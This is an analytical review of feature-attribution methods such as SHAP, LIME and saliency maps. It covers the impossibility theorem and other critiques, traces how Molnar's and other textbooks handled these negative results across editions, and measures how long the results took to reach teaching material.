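Training might steer networks away from awkward models like those in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attributions on networks trained on eight standard data sets. Five were tables covering wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone age. The other three were the image sets MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each data set, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test cases per network.

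They found the right answers by brute force. For each case, they made 20 copies, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs. The first task was to tell whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it. The second was to tell whether the feature mattered, meaning that the output varied more than in 80% of comparable cases. They then tried to predict these answers by applying 40 different thresholds to the attribution score for the first task and to its absolute value for the second.

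SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets and failed on others. On the image datasets, every method performed near chance.

These results agree with the theorem, but part of the failure probably comes from the test's rule for interpreting scores. For a linear model, the formula Silva checked multiplies a feature's coefficient by the feature's difference from its baseline mean. Someone with below-average savings therefore gets a negative score for savings even if more savings would help. A rule that interprets a positive score as "increase this feature" is wrong for this person, although dividing the score by the difference would give the correct coefficient.

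This may also explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average values than with one of minimum values. No feature can be below its minimum, so with that baseline the score always has the same sign as the average slope along the path. Other researchers do read attributions by their sign, so the experiments are good evidence against that practice, but they are weaker evidence that the scores contain no useful information.

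The image results matter less in practice because few people use a saliency map to find out whether one pixel should be 10% brighter. Bilodeau and colleagues treated every pixel as a separate feature and tested ten per image, while their version of SHAP for images blocked out groups of pixels.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The worst-case bound rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in a rich class, but a user could still be right about most of the models people train.

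The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, because their coefficients can be recovered from the attributions as just described, except when the feature's value equals the baseline average. Its Shapley value is then zero whatever the coefficient is. Limiting how fast the output can change doesn't avoid the theorem, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that their proof still works for piecewise linear models with such a limit.

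The proof doesn't cover SHAP with conditional sampling. The researchers expect a similar result there, but proving it would need a different technique, and they leave that to future work.

The theorem also covers only a single attribution, and two are more informative. For f(x) = x² − x with the same baseline, the attribution is −0.67 at x = 1 and −0.56 at x = 1.1. The difference is 0.11, exactly the change in the prediction. Completeness guarantees that the totals of any two attributions with the same baseline differ by the change in the prediction. But comparing the model's two predictions directly is a simpler way to find that change.

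Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing just that. Suppose a model's output can't change by more than 1 per unit of the feature, and an auditor wants to find any effect of at least 0.01 that occurs within a change of 0.05. Such an effect stays nonzero within 0.01 of its peak, so five queries spaced 0.01 apart are certain to detect it. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels of a watermark and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that roughly 20,000 random queries would detect more than 90% of effects without false alarms.

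For very small changes, the plain gradient takes less computation. It can provably show whether a model responds to a small enough change in a feature, whereas complete and linear methods can't, however small the change. But how small the change must be depends on the model, which the proof fixes before choosing the size. For any size chosen in advance, the gradient will also give the wrong answer on a model that is flat at x and steep just beyond it.

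### Do Shapley values measure importance?

Critics had objected to Shapley values before the theorem. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) gave a counterexample with one feature, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average prediction is 0, so someone with x = 1, whose prediction is 2, gets a Shapley value of 2. Because x is above average and its score is positive, this person might try to raise x further, but any change would lower the prediction, since 2 is the model's maximum. The later theorem shows that examples like this exist for any input and any rich class of models.

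Another of their examples reuses the product x₁x₂, this time with independent features that average zero. Each feature still gets half the credit, however much their sizes differ. At (10, 0.1) the prediction is 1 and both features get 0.5. Adding 0.1 to x₂ would double the prediction, while adding 0.1 to x₁ would raise it only to 1.01. Equal shares are defensible because doubling either feature doubles the prediction, but they don't help someone who wants to know which small change would affect the prediction most.

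Defenders of Shapley values often point out that no other method satisfies the same axioms. Kumar and colleagues answer that this uniqueness depends on the additivity axiom, which requires the attributions for the sum of two games to equal the sum of their separate attributions. Game theorists have called this axiom "mathematically convenient". Without it, dividing the total equally among all features that have any effect would also satisfy the remaining axioms.

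They also question how useful the scores are to people. A Shapley explanation compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not be the prediction for any real case. They cite a study in which data scientists often misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for use, and another that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Because these studies concern users' habits, better training might change their results, but it would not change the counterexamples.

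Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang began a separate line of criticism in 2023, based on logic. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, and irrelevant otherwise. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a family of models with two binary features. One of these models is shown here.

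| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the output is 1. x₁ = 1 guarantees this output, so x₂ is irrelevant. If all four inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0. Revealing x₁ first raises the average from 0 to 1, and revealing it after x₂ lowers the average from 2 to 1. These effects cancel, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0, while x₂ gets 1 despite being irrelevant.

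Earlier examples of this kind looked artificial because they involved classifiers with numbered classes. Létoffé and colleagues therefore show that the same thing happens in regression models, including smooth ones and ones whose output can only change at a limited rate.

The scores in this example correctly divide the difference between this prediction and the average. SHAP counts inputs where x₁ = 0 because they are part of that average, and for those inputs x₂ decides whether the output is −5 or 3. But anyone who infers from x₁'s score of 0 that x₁ doesn't matter will be wrong, because changing x₁ to 0 would triple the output, while changing x₂ would have no effect. The cancer-trial study relied on the same inference from a score near zero.

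In the slides for a July 2026 talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) reports counts of such cases across all 65,536 functions with four binary inputs and one binary output.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one | 61.72% | 105,184 |
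| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest score of all | 1.90% | 1,664 |

The percentages make the problems look more frequent than they are. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 across all functions. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at most 10% of these inputs and came first for at most 0.16%. The models people train are not a random sample of all such functions, so the rates could be higher or lower in practice.

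The slides state that rigorous explanation with LIME or SHAP "is a myth", but Marques-Silva still uses Shapley's theory. He blames the average prediction, which is the quantity SHAP divides among the features, and proposes replacing it. In his version, a set of features is worth 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0, as the logical definition requires.

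This repair requires determining which sets of features guarantee the prediction, which the slides class as impractical for neural networks as of 2022. A faster version checks only a sample of inputs, so its guarantee covers only that sample. The new scores also always add up to 1, so the auditor in the lending example can't use them to find out where the applicant's four points came from.

In a blog post, *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Molnar answers critics of explanation methods in general and argues against what he calls "explainability perfectionism". He once got a shock from touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, but he still thinks toasters are worth having. Likewise, he argues, a scenario in which a method misleads isn't enough reason to abandon it. He adds that SHAP values reproduce the slope of a linear regression and the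 curves of an additive model.

The second of these examples seems to contradict the theorem, because the models in the theorem's proof are additive too. They are compatible because Molnar plots the SHAP values of many cases, which together trace the curve, whereas a customer who receives one explanation sees a single point on it. His argument is a reason not to give up SHAP altogether, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular use is safe. The theorem does, at least when SHAP is used to decide what to change.

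### What do texts about SHAP teach?

In the preface to his 2023 book on SHAP, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models With SHAP*, Molnar describes his relationship with the method as a mix of admiration and frustration. Leanpub's sales page for the book is more positive, presenting SHAP as "the Swiss army knife of machine learning interpretability".

In a copy of Molnar's textbook marked 2025, the chapters that explain the theory of SHAP don't mention Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. It would have been useful there, because Molnar explains what each axiom implies for interpretation. He writes that completeness, which he calls efficiency, lets readers treat the scores as contributions to the prediction. Gradients don't add up to the prediction, so he finds them "more challenging to interpret". That is reasonable for an auditor who wants to account for a total. For an applicant deciding what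 to change, the theorem suggests that completeness is a drawback, because it is one of the two properties that make the scores unreliable. Molnar also says that LIME satisfies completeness, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues list it among the methods that don't.

The book does warn against the misuse that the theorem is about, in a section of the interactions chapter titled "SHAP values are different from a 'what-if' analysis". The section is among the worked examples, where readers are more likely to see it than at the back. The five-page limitations chapter near the end has ten headings, including "SHAP values don't enable user actions", a complaint Kumar and colleagues also made, and "No consensus on what an attribution should look like". This report doesn't grade that chapter because the headings don't show whether Molnar gives the theorem as a reason.

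Biecek and Burzykowski's book came out in 2021, before the theorem. They warn that Shapley values can mislead when a model isn't additive, which overlaps with what Kumar and colleagues had written about products. But this warning may make readers too confident in Shapley values for additive models, where they can also mislead. The models in the first table, for example, have only one feature and therefore no interactions.

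Recent teaching also reaches people who oversee models. *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026) is a set of slides for a book club at the NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators. Its listed goals include ways of interpreting Shapley values and some alternative approaches. These are sensible goals for regulators, who have to decide what they can conclude from an insurer's explanation, but it is unclear from them whether Sheh covers the theorem.

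The chapter *Shapley Values and Additive Explanations* in Soetewey's online book (2026) gets the grade "absent". It ends with five cautions: correlated features, the amount of computation required, random variation between runs, dependence on the baseline, and the difference between predictive attributions and causal effects. These cautions don't include the theorem or the criticisms by Kumar and colleagues and by Marques-Silva.

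The last caution is close to the theorem but does not cover it. Soetewey writes that the scores "summarize model behavior, not causal response to manipulations", which warns readers not to assume that changing a feature in the real world would change the real outcome. A reader could heed this warning and still make the more basic mistake that the theorem concerns, which is to assume that changing the feature would change the model's own output in the direction of the score.

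The chapter's own example shows how easily this could happen. Soetewey trains a random forest to predict house prices around Boston from six features and explains one prediction, 18.2 against a baseline of 22.3. The feature "lstat", the percentage of lower-status residents, has the largest average absolute score of the six across 40 cases, 3.40, but its score for this prediction is only 0.09. The score is probably small because the neighbourhood's value, 11.7, is close to typical, so replacing it with baseline values makes little difference on average. The score doesn't show how the prediction would change if the value rose to 13, though a reader could naturally take it to mean that the model hardly responds to "lstat" in this neighbourhood.

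The same output also shows that an estimated attribution is only approximately complete. The scores and the baseline add up to 18.62 instead of 18.25. This error of 0.37 is larger than the scores of three of the six features, although the text says the difference should be near zero. More random orderings would reduce the error but wouldn't answer the question about "lstat".

Soetewey does teach a method that can answer this question. His recommended workflow has readers look at individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves before they compute Shapley values. An ICE curve shows how the model's prediction for a single case changes as one feature varies. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly in this way. However, the chapter doesn't explain that Shapley values can't replace ICE curves for this question.

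## What changed when textbooks were revised?

Molnar has published three editions of *Interpretable Machine Learning*, in February 2019, March 2022 and March 2025. The first appeared four months after the saliency sanity checks and before the other three groups of results, and the third appeared after all of them. Comparing the same passages across editions shows how he handled each result. Masís has revised his book once, as have Hall and Gill.

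An author can add, move, or remove a passage, reword it so that its meaning or emphasis changes, or leave it alone. Corrected spelling and new contractions count here as leaving it alone.

The edition dates are approximate because Molnar also changes the online book between editions. His changelog lists added material on a counterfactual method under March 2019, but Susanne Dandl and colleagues published the method in 2020. The second-edition text quoted below advertises his 2023 book on SHAP, so it may include sentences he wrote after March 2022.

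### Early warnings in the first edition

The 2019 book has chapters on LIME and Shapley values but none on SHAP or saliency maps. Molnar explains that he concentrates on tabular data and established methods because keeping up with everything published "would be madness". He doesn't cite the sanity-check paper, which was already public, but he had no need to, because the book doesn't teach the saliency maps that the paper tested.

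Molnar gives SHAP only a few sentences, in the chapter on Shapley values. He describes it as an alternative formulation with sparse results (many values are zero) and calls this sparsity the biggest difference from classic Shapley values. Six years later, in the chapter *SHAP*, he agrees that SHAP is "just a rebranding of Shapley values". He also doubts that the scores would still be valid Shapley values with a penalty added to make them sparse.

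Molnar's 2019 chapter on Shapley values already warns about unrealistic inputs. According to the changelog, he added the warning in November 2018, a year before Slack and colleagues showed how to exploit this drawback. Computing a Shapley value involves inputs that combine feature values from two real cases, and he compares the result to a "Frankenstein Monster". He writes that he knows of no research on how these inputs affect the scores and no proposed fix, and suggests treating correlated features as a single player.

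In 2019, Molnar also warned against the use of Shapley values that the impossibility theorem later ruled out. He wrote that they can't support a claim such as that earning €300 more a year would raise someone's credit score by five points, because a Shapley value is a single number per feature, whereas LIME supplies a small prediction model that one can query. The theorem goes further and shows that the applicant can't reliably infer from that number even whether the score would rise or fall. But a reader who followed the 2019 advice would already have avoided the mistake.

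The first edition was good on problems that someone could find by thinking about how a method works, but weaker on problems that researchers found by experiment. Most of those experiments had not yet been run.

### Two ways a result entered the second edition

The March 2022 changelog lists a new chapter on SHAP and the start of a section on interpreting neural networks. It doesn't name the saliency chapter, but that chapter is missing from the 2019 table of contents and present in the second edition, so Molnar must have added it between the two.

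Both editions that have a saliency chapter include the sanity checks in it. Molnar reports which methods passed and which failed, and compares insensitive methods to edge detectors. He ends his discussion of limitations by asking for "no more invention of new saliency methods" and more attention to evaluation.

Molnar's book already had a chapter on LIME when the work on fooling it appeared, so comparing the editions can show how much that work changed the chapter. In the second edition, Molnar adds two sentences as the last limitation, saying that a data scientist can manipulate LIME explanations to hide biases and that this makes the explanations harder to trust. The limitation about unrealistic sampling, three paragraphs earlier, is the same as in 2019, although unrealistic sampling makes the manipulation possible. He again concludes that LIME is "very promising" but still in development.

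The chapter's other changes, a new image example and a longer explanation of how LIME can use features other than the model's own, are unrelated to manipulation. The grade is clearly "caveat" because the earlier edition shows what the chapter looked like without the negative result, which one usually has to guess.

Verena Haunschmid, who wrote the section on images, replaced an example from the original LIME paper with a bowl of bread that a network labels "bagel". Both the old and new versions call the prediction and explanation "very reasonable" on the evidence that the highlighted region looks right. In the saliency chapter of the same book, Molnar makes fun of this standard with an imaginary researcher who thinks the explanations look about right and wants to publish the paper already. A chapter can list a negative result among its limitations and still use reasoning that the result should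 discourage.

### What Molnar set out to change in 2025

Molnar describes the third edition on its front page as both a small and a big update. He added two chapters on methods and two introductory ones, reorganised the introduction, deepened the data examples and put tips and warnings in boxes. According to the changelog, he also moved the methods that explain single predictions ahead of those that describe a whole model, so readers now reach LIME and SHAP earlier. He doesn't list any negative result as a reason for these changes.

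The boxes could still matter a great deal for negative results, because a warning in the middle of an explanation reaches people who would never read the limitations. In *Saliency Maps*, Molnar uses one to highlight an existing warning that the choice of reference image has a big effect on the explanation. In the second edition, this warning was part of an ordinary paragraph. It now appears before the first method, where someone about to compute a map needs it.

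### The saliency limitations, three years later

The limitations are almost identical in the second and third editions. Molnar still calls the state of the field "very unsatisfactory" and says readers have to "wait a little bit for more research". Much of that research had appeared by March 2025, but the chapter omits Yona and Greenfeld's questions about the images used in the sanity checks, Binder and colleagues' finding that noise helps a method to pass, and Hedström and colleagues' attempt to repair the tests.

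Molnar reports only one criticism of the sanity checks in either edition, from Tomsett and colleagues. Despite its similar title, their paper isn't a reply to the sanity checks, because it examines occlusion tests. Readers of the third edition therefore learn that the checks have critics but don't see the strongest objections.

Molnar did edit the chapter, so he hadn't simply skipped it. He corrected a misspelt title and changed the number of classes that the example network can distinguish from more than 20,000 to 1,000. (A joke in the next paragraph still refers to "the 20k classes".) Some errors survived, including these:

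- The list of methods that the sanity-check paper tested leaves out Grad-CAM, but two lines later Grad-CAM is one of the two that passed.
- In the example of a saturated unit, the output should be 0, but the second edition gives it as 1. In the third, Molnar keeps the 1 and adds a reason for it, "since the weights are negative".

An error in describing another negative result could mislead someone choosing a method. Kindermans and colleagues (2019) added the same constant to every input and adjusted the network so that its predictions stayed the same. For example, the model f(x) = 2x predicts 2 at x = 1. After a shift of 3, the input is 4, and the adjusted model g(x) = 2x − 6 still predicts 2. The gradient is 2 for both models, but gradient times input rises from 2 to 8, and so does integrated gradients with a baseline of zero.

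In both editions, Molnar reports that the gradient stays the same but "the explanations changed", and he names the plain gradient among the methods examined. A reader would conclude that the plain gradient failed this test, but it can't have failed if the gradient didn't change. The example also shows that the failure depends on the baseline. If the baseline shifts with the data, from 0 to 3, integrated gradients gives (4 − 3) × 2 = 2, as before.

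### A new box that recommends comparing methods

The only addition to the limitations in *Saliency Maps* is a box headed "Compare multiple methods". In it, Molnar warns that small changes to an image can completely alter an explanation while the prediction stays the same. He tells readers to "always validate explanations with multiple methods to ensure robustness".

The warning is right that one method can give different maps for two nearly identical images, but the advice doesn't address this problem. To detect it, one has to run the same method on slightly altered copies of the image. Running a second method on the original image won't reveal it, because the two methods could agree on that image and both give different maps when it is altered.

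Readers who compare methods also need a rule for what to do when the methods conflict, and the box doesn't include one. The chapter's examples show that such a rule would be hard to write. For the "greyhound" photograph, a majority vote would reject Grad-CAM because its map is the only one that leaves out the dog, yet Grad-CAM is one of the two methods that Molnar reports as passing the sanity checks. The majority would be the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which are so closely related that their agreement is unsurprising.

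For a picture of ramen, SmoothGrad highlights the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlights the egg and the upper part of the bowl. Both methods highlight the egg, so a reader who followed the box might conclude that the network recognises soup bowls by their eggs. After considering both maps, Molnar writes, "We just do not know." This comment, which was already in the second edition, is a better guide than the box he added.

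### SHAP and LIME

Molnar's warning about deliberate deception with SHAP hardly changed. The second edition has "It is possible to create intentionally misleading interpretations with SHAP", and the third changes "It is" to "It's". The rest of the passage, including a joke about the evil data scientist who would welcome this, is the same. Molnar still presents the problem as misuse and doesn't connect it with the unrealistic inputs he discusses earlier in the chapter.

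He revised the passage on unrealistic inputs far more thoroughly. In the second edition, he writes that it is "necessary" to fill in missing features independently of the others, then that "the solution" would be to sample them conditionally, which leaves the reader unsure which to do. In the third edition, he drops both claims. He explains that conditional sampling changes the game that the Shapley values solve, and therefore what they mean, and credits a version of this sampling to Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021). He also adds a warning box explaining that an unused feature can get a nonzero score under conditional sampling, a point he had previously made in the section on TreeSHAP.

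The three editions show progress on this problem. In 2019 Molnar knew of no research on it. By 2025 he described two kinds of Shapley value, used to answer different questions, and a drawback of each. This revision also most affects how someone would use SHAP, because they now have to choose between the two kinds before computing anything.

A change in the software prompted part of this revision. TreeSHAP, the fast version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, originally used something close to conditional sampling, but the SHAP package now uses independent sampling by default. Molnar therefore limits his warning about unintuitive attributions to the older, "path-dependent" version. Just above that warning, he still lists as a limitation that KernelSHAP ignores dependence between features, although he writes earlier in the chapter that the package no longer uses KernelSHAP. This could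 mislead users of the current default, who face the same problem because it comes from independent sampling, not from how the average is estimated.

The most surprising change in the chapter *LIME* is that the third edition drops Molnar's advice on when to use the method. In the first two editions, he recommends LIME for lay people and those with very little time. He advises against it where the law may require a full explanation, and adds that debugging also requires all the reasons instead of a few. The changelog entries on the revision don't explain why this advice was removed.

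One could defend removing the half of the old advice that was based on LIME's failure to provide complete attributions, since the impossibility theorem shows that completeness can be a drawback when someone wants to know what to change. But the other half was sound, because an explanation limited to a few features can hide the fault a programmer is looking for. Without that half, the chapter is more permissive about LIME than it was in 2019, when researchers knew of fewer problems.

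| Passage in Molnar's book | From first to second edition | From second to third edition |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks for saliency maps | Added with the chapter | None |
| Plea for scrutiny over new saliency methods | Added with the chapter | None |
| Effect of the reference image | Added with the chapter | Moved into a box |
| Advice to compare saliency methods | Not yet present | Added |
| Hiding biases from LIME | Added | None |
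| LIME unsuitable for legal compliance and debugging | None | Removed |
| Final verdict on LIME | None | None |
| Hiding biases from SHAP | Added with the chapter | None |
| Unrealistic inputs in SHAP | Added with the chapter | Reworded, partly moved into a box |

Where the last column has "None", the earlier edition already listed the result as a limitation. The second edition presented both the sanity checks and the manipulation of LIME and SHAP as caveats, and the third still does. Molnar could have taught readers to run the sanity checks by adding one more box, since the procedure takes only a few steps and he already lists software that computes the saliency maps.

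### What the reference list includes

*References*, the bibliography of Molnar's third edition, is the best evidence of whether the book covers the newer results. He moved his citations there from footnotes, so a paper that isn't listed probably isn't discussed in the book.

| Result | Listed | Not listed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checks and replies | Adebayo and colleagues; Tomsett and colleagues | Yona and Greenfeld; Binder and colleagues; Hedström and colleagues |
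| Manipulation of LIME and SHAP | Slack and colleagues | |
| Disagreement problem | Flora and colleagues | Krishna and colleagues |
| Impossibility theorems and other criticism of Shapley values | Bilodeau and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues; Létoffé and colleagues |

Molnar's list includes several works from 2024, so its age can't explain the omissions. These include the PNAS version of the impossibility theorem and shapiq, a software package for interactions between features. He recommends shapiq in a box in the SHAP chapter. The list omits Kumar and colleagues' criticism of Shapley values, which was more than four years old by then. This suggests that a revision is more likely to add a new tool than an old objection, although one package and one paper are weak evidence for a general rule.

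The paper is in the bibliography, but Molnar doesn't mention its theorem among the limitations in the *SHAP* chapter, where it would have been most useful. He writes there that people can misinterpret Shapley values, but doesn't describe how. He doesn't cite the theorem in the chapters on LIME and saliency maps either, although it covers integrated gradients. Because of the bibliography entry, the lowest grade the third edition could get on this result is "cited" rather than "absent".

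The disagreement problem is a similar case. Krishna and colleagues, who named it, aren't listed, but a preprint by Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) is. It compares explanation methods and, according to its title, quantifies their disagreement. So Molnar knew of work on the subject when he added the box that recommends comparing methods. Citing the preprint there would have warned readers that the methods might disagree.

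### The cancer example

The most serious correction in the third edition is to Molnar's own analysis. Earlier editions explained models that predict cervical cancer from women's medical records. He writes in the changelog that he had miscoded the outcome, "so all interpretations were reversed". He replaced the data with measurements of penguins instead of correcting the labels, because he no longer thought the cancer data suited the book.

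Shapley values can't reveal such an error, because they add up correctly either way. In one of the 2019 examples, Molnar explains a predicted cancer probability of 0.43, which is 0.41 above the average after rounding. The number of diagnosed sexually transmitted diseases contributes most to the increase. If someone swapped the two labels in an example like this, the model would give a probability of 0.57, and the difference from the average would be −0.41. Every attribution would keep its size and change its sign, so completeness would still hold, but the number of diagnosed diseases would appear to lower the risk of cancer the most.

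The changelog doesn't list which examples the error affected. Molnar was mistaken about what the model predicted, but the methods explained the model they were given, so the error isn't evidence against them. It does show that plausibility is a weak check. Hall and Gill suggest trusting an explanation when its important variables fit domain knowledge, but a reversed explanation has the same important variables in the same order. Only the direction of their effects is wrong, and that is easy to miss when a feature could reasonably affect the prediction either way.

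Molnar had found a related problem earlier. According to the 2022 changelog, the book's logistic regression model predicted the class "Healthy", but the text interpreted it as predicting "Cancer". He corrected the signs in that chapter, but the wider error was not found until the next revision.

Molnar was honest to publish the admission, and few textbook authors keep a public changelog. But most readers won't see the admission. On the front page, Molnar describes the penguin data only as "more accessible" and refers readers to the changelog for "a lot of small things" that he fixed. People who had taught or cited the cancer examples would need to know that the interpretations were backwards, but nothing on the front page would prompt them to check the changelog.

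### Masís, and Hall and Gill

Masís changed how he recommends SHAP between his two editions. In 2021 he wrote that SHAP values "mean something", and in 2023 that they are "supported by theory". The second wording is more specific and easier to defend, because Shapley's axioms single out one way of dividing a prediction. Molnar similarly argues that SHAP has a solid theoretical foundation.

When Masís's second edition came out in October 2023, the impossibility theorem was already public as a preprint, so the theory did not all support SHAP. Both wordings leave unclear what SHAP values mean. The change counts as reworded, and it makes SHAP sound better established without making clear what it is established for.

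The new material Masís advertises for the second edition of *Interpretable Machine Learning with Python* consists of methods and tools. The list on the book's code page begins with transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Readers learn to visualise a transformer's layers and attention heads, and to use integrated gradients to see which tokens are responsible for a predicted label. They also get a crash course on the Learning Interpretability Tool and new and updated use cases.

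Choosing a baseline for integrated gradients is harder with text than with images. An analyst can use a black or grey image as the baseline for a photograph, but a sentence has no obvious equivalent. The analyst has to choose a neutral token or an empty input, and the scores are relative to that choice. The result about completeness is more relevant to the second edition than to the first because readers now have another method that satisfies completeness and that they could misinterpret.

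Hall and Gill revised their report in August 2019, after only sixteen months. According to the publisher's description of the second edition, they added "new, exact model explanation techniques" and put less emphasis on the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

"Exact" probably refers to Shapley explanations, which Hall and Gill call accurate in the same edition. An exact method avoids random error, but it can still rely on unrealistic inputs, so the word may lead readers to trust more than the arithmetic. Hall and Gill can't be blamed for leaving out the experiments on fooling SHAP, which weren't public yet.

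Hall and Gill both worked for H2O.ai, which had a commercial interest in explanation techniques. The second edition advertises the company's software as a way to help data scientists "establish trust in their work" through interpretable models, post-hoc explanations and bias tests. This doesn't show that the advertisement influenced the text, and their section on limitations is evidence that they didn't write the report simply to sell explanations.

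Giving less weight to the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability may have mattered more than adding new techniques. People who believe that an interpretable model must be less accurate have a strong reason to train a complex one and explain it afterwards. If the loss of accuracy is often small, they can use the interpretable model and avoid the problems of attribution altogether. Hall and Gill already advised this for high-stakes decisions, and the change makes their advice easier to follow.

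## How long do negative results take to reach teaching material?

Molnar's three editions give dates for a single book. Comparing several texts requires defining when the lag starts and ends. Here it starts in the month of the first preprint, because people in this field read and cite preprints. Starting at formal publication would, for example, give Mucsányi and colleagues a negative lag, because they cited the disagreement study before its journal version came out.

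The clock stops at the first dated version of a text that includes the result. Dates are scarce, and a web page can change long before its author gives the new version a number. Molnar describes his book as under continuous development, much like software. The table therefore uses these rules, with all lags in months:

- "≤ 41" means that a version from 41 months after the preprint includes the result. The author may have added it earlier.
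- "> 47" means that the text came out 47 months after the preprint without the result. This lag is open, and it may never end.
- Where only the year of a text is known, an included result counts from December and a missing one from January, so that neither bound is too tight.
- An entry in the bibliography counts as inclusion, marked "cited".

| Result | First preprint | Published | Molnar | Mucsányi and colleagues | Bau | Other texts |
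|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency sanity checks | October 2018 | December 2018 | ≤ 41 | ≤ 60 | ≤ 71 | Thampi ≤ 45; Lee ≤ 50 |
| Fooling LIME and SHAP | November 2019 | February 2020 | ≤ 28 | > 47 | > 58 | Biecek and Burzykowski > 14 |
| Disagreement problem | February 2022 | 2024 | > 37 | ≤ 20 (cited) | > 31 | Silva > 44 |
| Impossibility theorem | December 2022 | January 2024 | ≤ 27 (cited) | > 10 | > 21 | Soetewey > 37 |

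Molnar's cells come from his releases of March 2022 and March 2025, those of Mucsányi and colleagues from October 2023, and Bau's from September 2024. The table omits the LMU Munich lectures because the relevant slides have no dates. Molnar's open lag for the disagreement problem refers to the study by Krishna and colleagues. He does cite the preprint by Flora and colleagues on the same subject, and counting that citation would change the cell to "≤ 37 (cited)".

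Teaching material can include a negative result and still misstate it. Bau writes that gradient-based maps hardly change when one scrambles the network's top layer, which is true of guided backpropagation but not of the plain gradient.

### One lag in full

Adebayo and colleagues posted their preprint on the sanity checks on 8 October 2018. Molnar released his first edition on 21 February 2019 without a chapter on saliency maps, so he must have added the passage on the checks later, at least four and a half months after the preprint. The second edition, which has the passage, came out on 4 March 2022, just under 41 months after the preprint.

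The upper bound assumes that the passage was in the book on the day of release. If Molnar could have added it to the online text later, the earliest certain date for it would be 13 March 2025, when he announced the third edition, and the upper bound would rise to 77 months.

Heosuab (2021), in *[포테이토 스터디] Pixel Attribution (Saliency Maps)*, summarised the chapter in Korean for a study group on 28 June 2021, so it was already online eight months before the release. If it included the passage on sanity checks by then, the lag was at most 33 months. But Heosuab doesn't mention the sanity checks, despite covering the other main limitations that Molnar's chapter describes, including the experiment that shifts every input by a constant. Either Molnar hadn't written the passage yet or Heosuab skipped it. The notes don't show which, so the bounds stay at 4.5 and 41 months.

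Even with an exact date, we could not tell much about how quickly Molnar incorporates negative results, because he had no saliency chapter to correct when the 2018 paper came out. Someone who starts writing about saliency maps in 2020 or 2021 will come across that paper while reading about the methods, so the lag mostly reflects when he took up the topic.

The same is true of texts written in one go. The sanity-check paper by Adebayo and colleagues was 71 months old when Bau wrote his notes, but he had very likely known about it for years, since an earlier MIT class listed him and Adebayo for the same session. Mucsányi and colleagues first gave their course in the winter of 2022/23, up to a year before their book, so their students may have heard about the checks sooner than the table suggests. Course slides have the same problem. A Cambridge student presented the sanity-check paper in early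 2025, but the lecturers could have assigned it in earlier years.

Only two closed lags in the table come from an author revising a chapter or book that already taught the method. Both are Molnar's, at 28 months for the work on fooling LIME and SHAP and 27 months for the impossibility theorem. They mainly reflect his release schedule rather than a consistent habit. His editions are three years apart, so a result published at a random time between two of them waits 18 months on average for the next edition, even if Molnar adds it to the website the same day.

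### Open lags

Averaging only the closed lags can make a result look faster than it is, because the average ignores texts that still omit the result. In the three texts with exact months, the work on fooling LIME and SHAP has a lag of 28 months, and the sanity checks have an average lag of 57. The work on fooling therefore looks like the faster of the two older results, but only one of the three texts includes it, while all three include the sanity checks.

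Keeping them means giving up on an average altogether. Of the twelve cells for these three texts, six are upper bounds and six are waits that may never end. One can still ask how often a text included a result of a given age:

| Age of the result when the text came out | Cells | Included |
|---|---|---|
| Under three years | 6 | 3, two of them only cited |
| Three to five years | 4 | 1 |
| Five years or more | 2 | 2 |

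The share of results included falls in the middle age group, whereas it should rise steadily with age if authors simply needed time. The only results included at three years or older are the sanity checks, so which result it is seems to matter more than how old it is. The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of twelve cells from three texts that aren't a random sample.

A survey of explainability courses would help, but there doesn't seem to be one that records when lecturers added any of these results.

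### Does print slow things down?

Print publication apparently does not add much delay. Thampi's book is the clearest test because its publisher, Manning, sells it in print. An early draft of the chapter, Manning's *Saliency Mapping*, already lists "how to perform sanity checks" among the things readers will learn. The draft is undated but must be older than the finished book of July 2022, so the lag was at most 45 months. The upper bound for Molnar's book, on the web, is similar at 41 months, and the true lag could be much shorter for either.

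Authors who publish online can add a result the day it appears, but they don't always do so. Bau's notes, which he put online in 2024, explain LIME and SHAP but omit the work on fooling them, which was nearly five years old by then. All three main texts include the original sanity-check finding, but none includes Yona and Greenfeld's reply, although Molnar could have changed *Saliency Maps* at any time.

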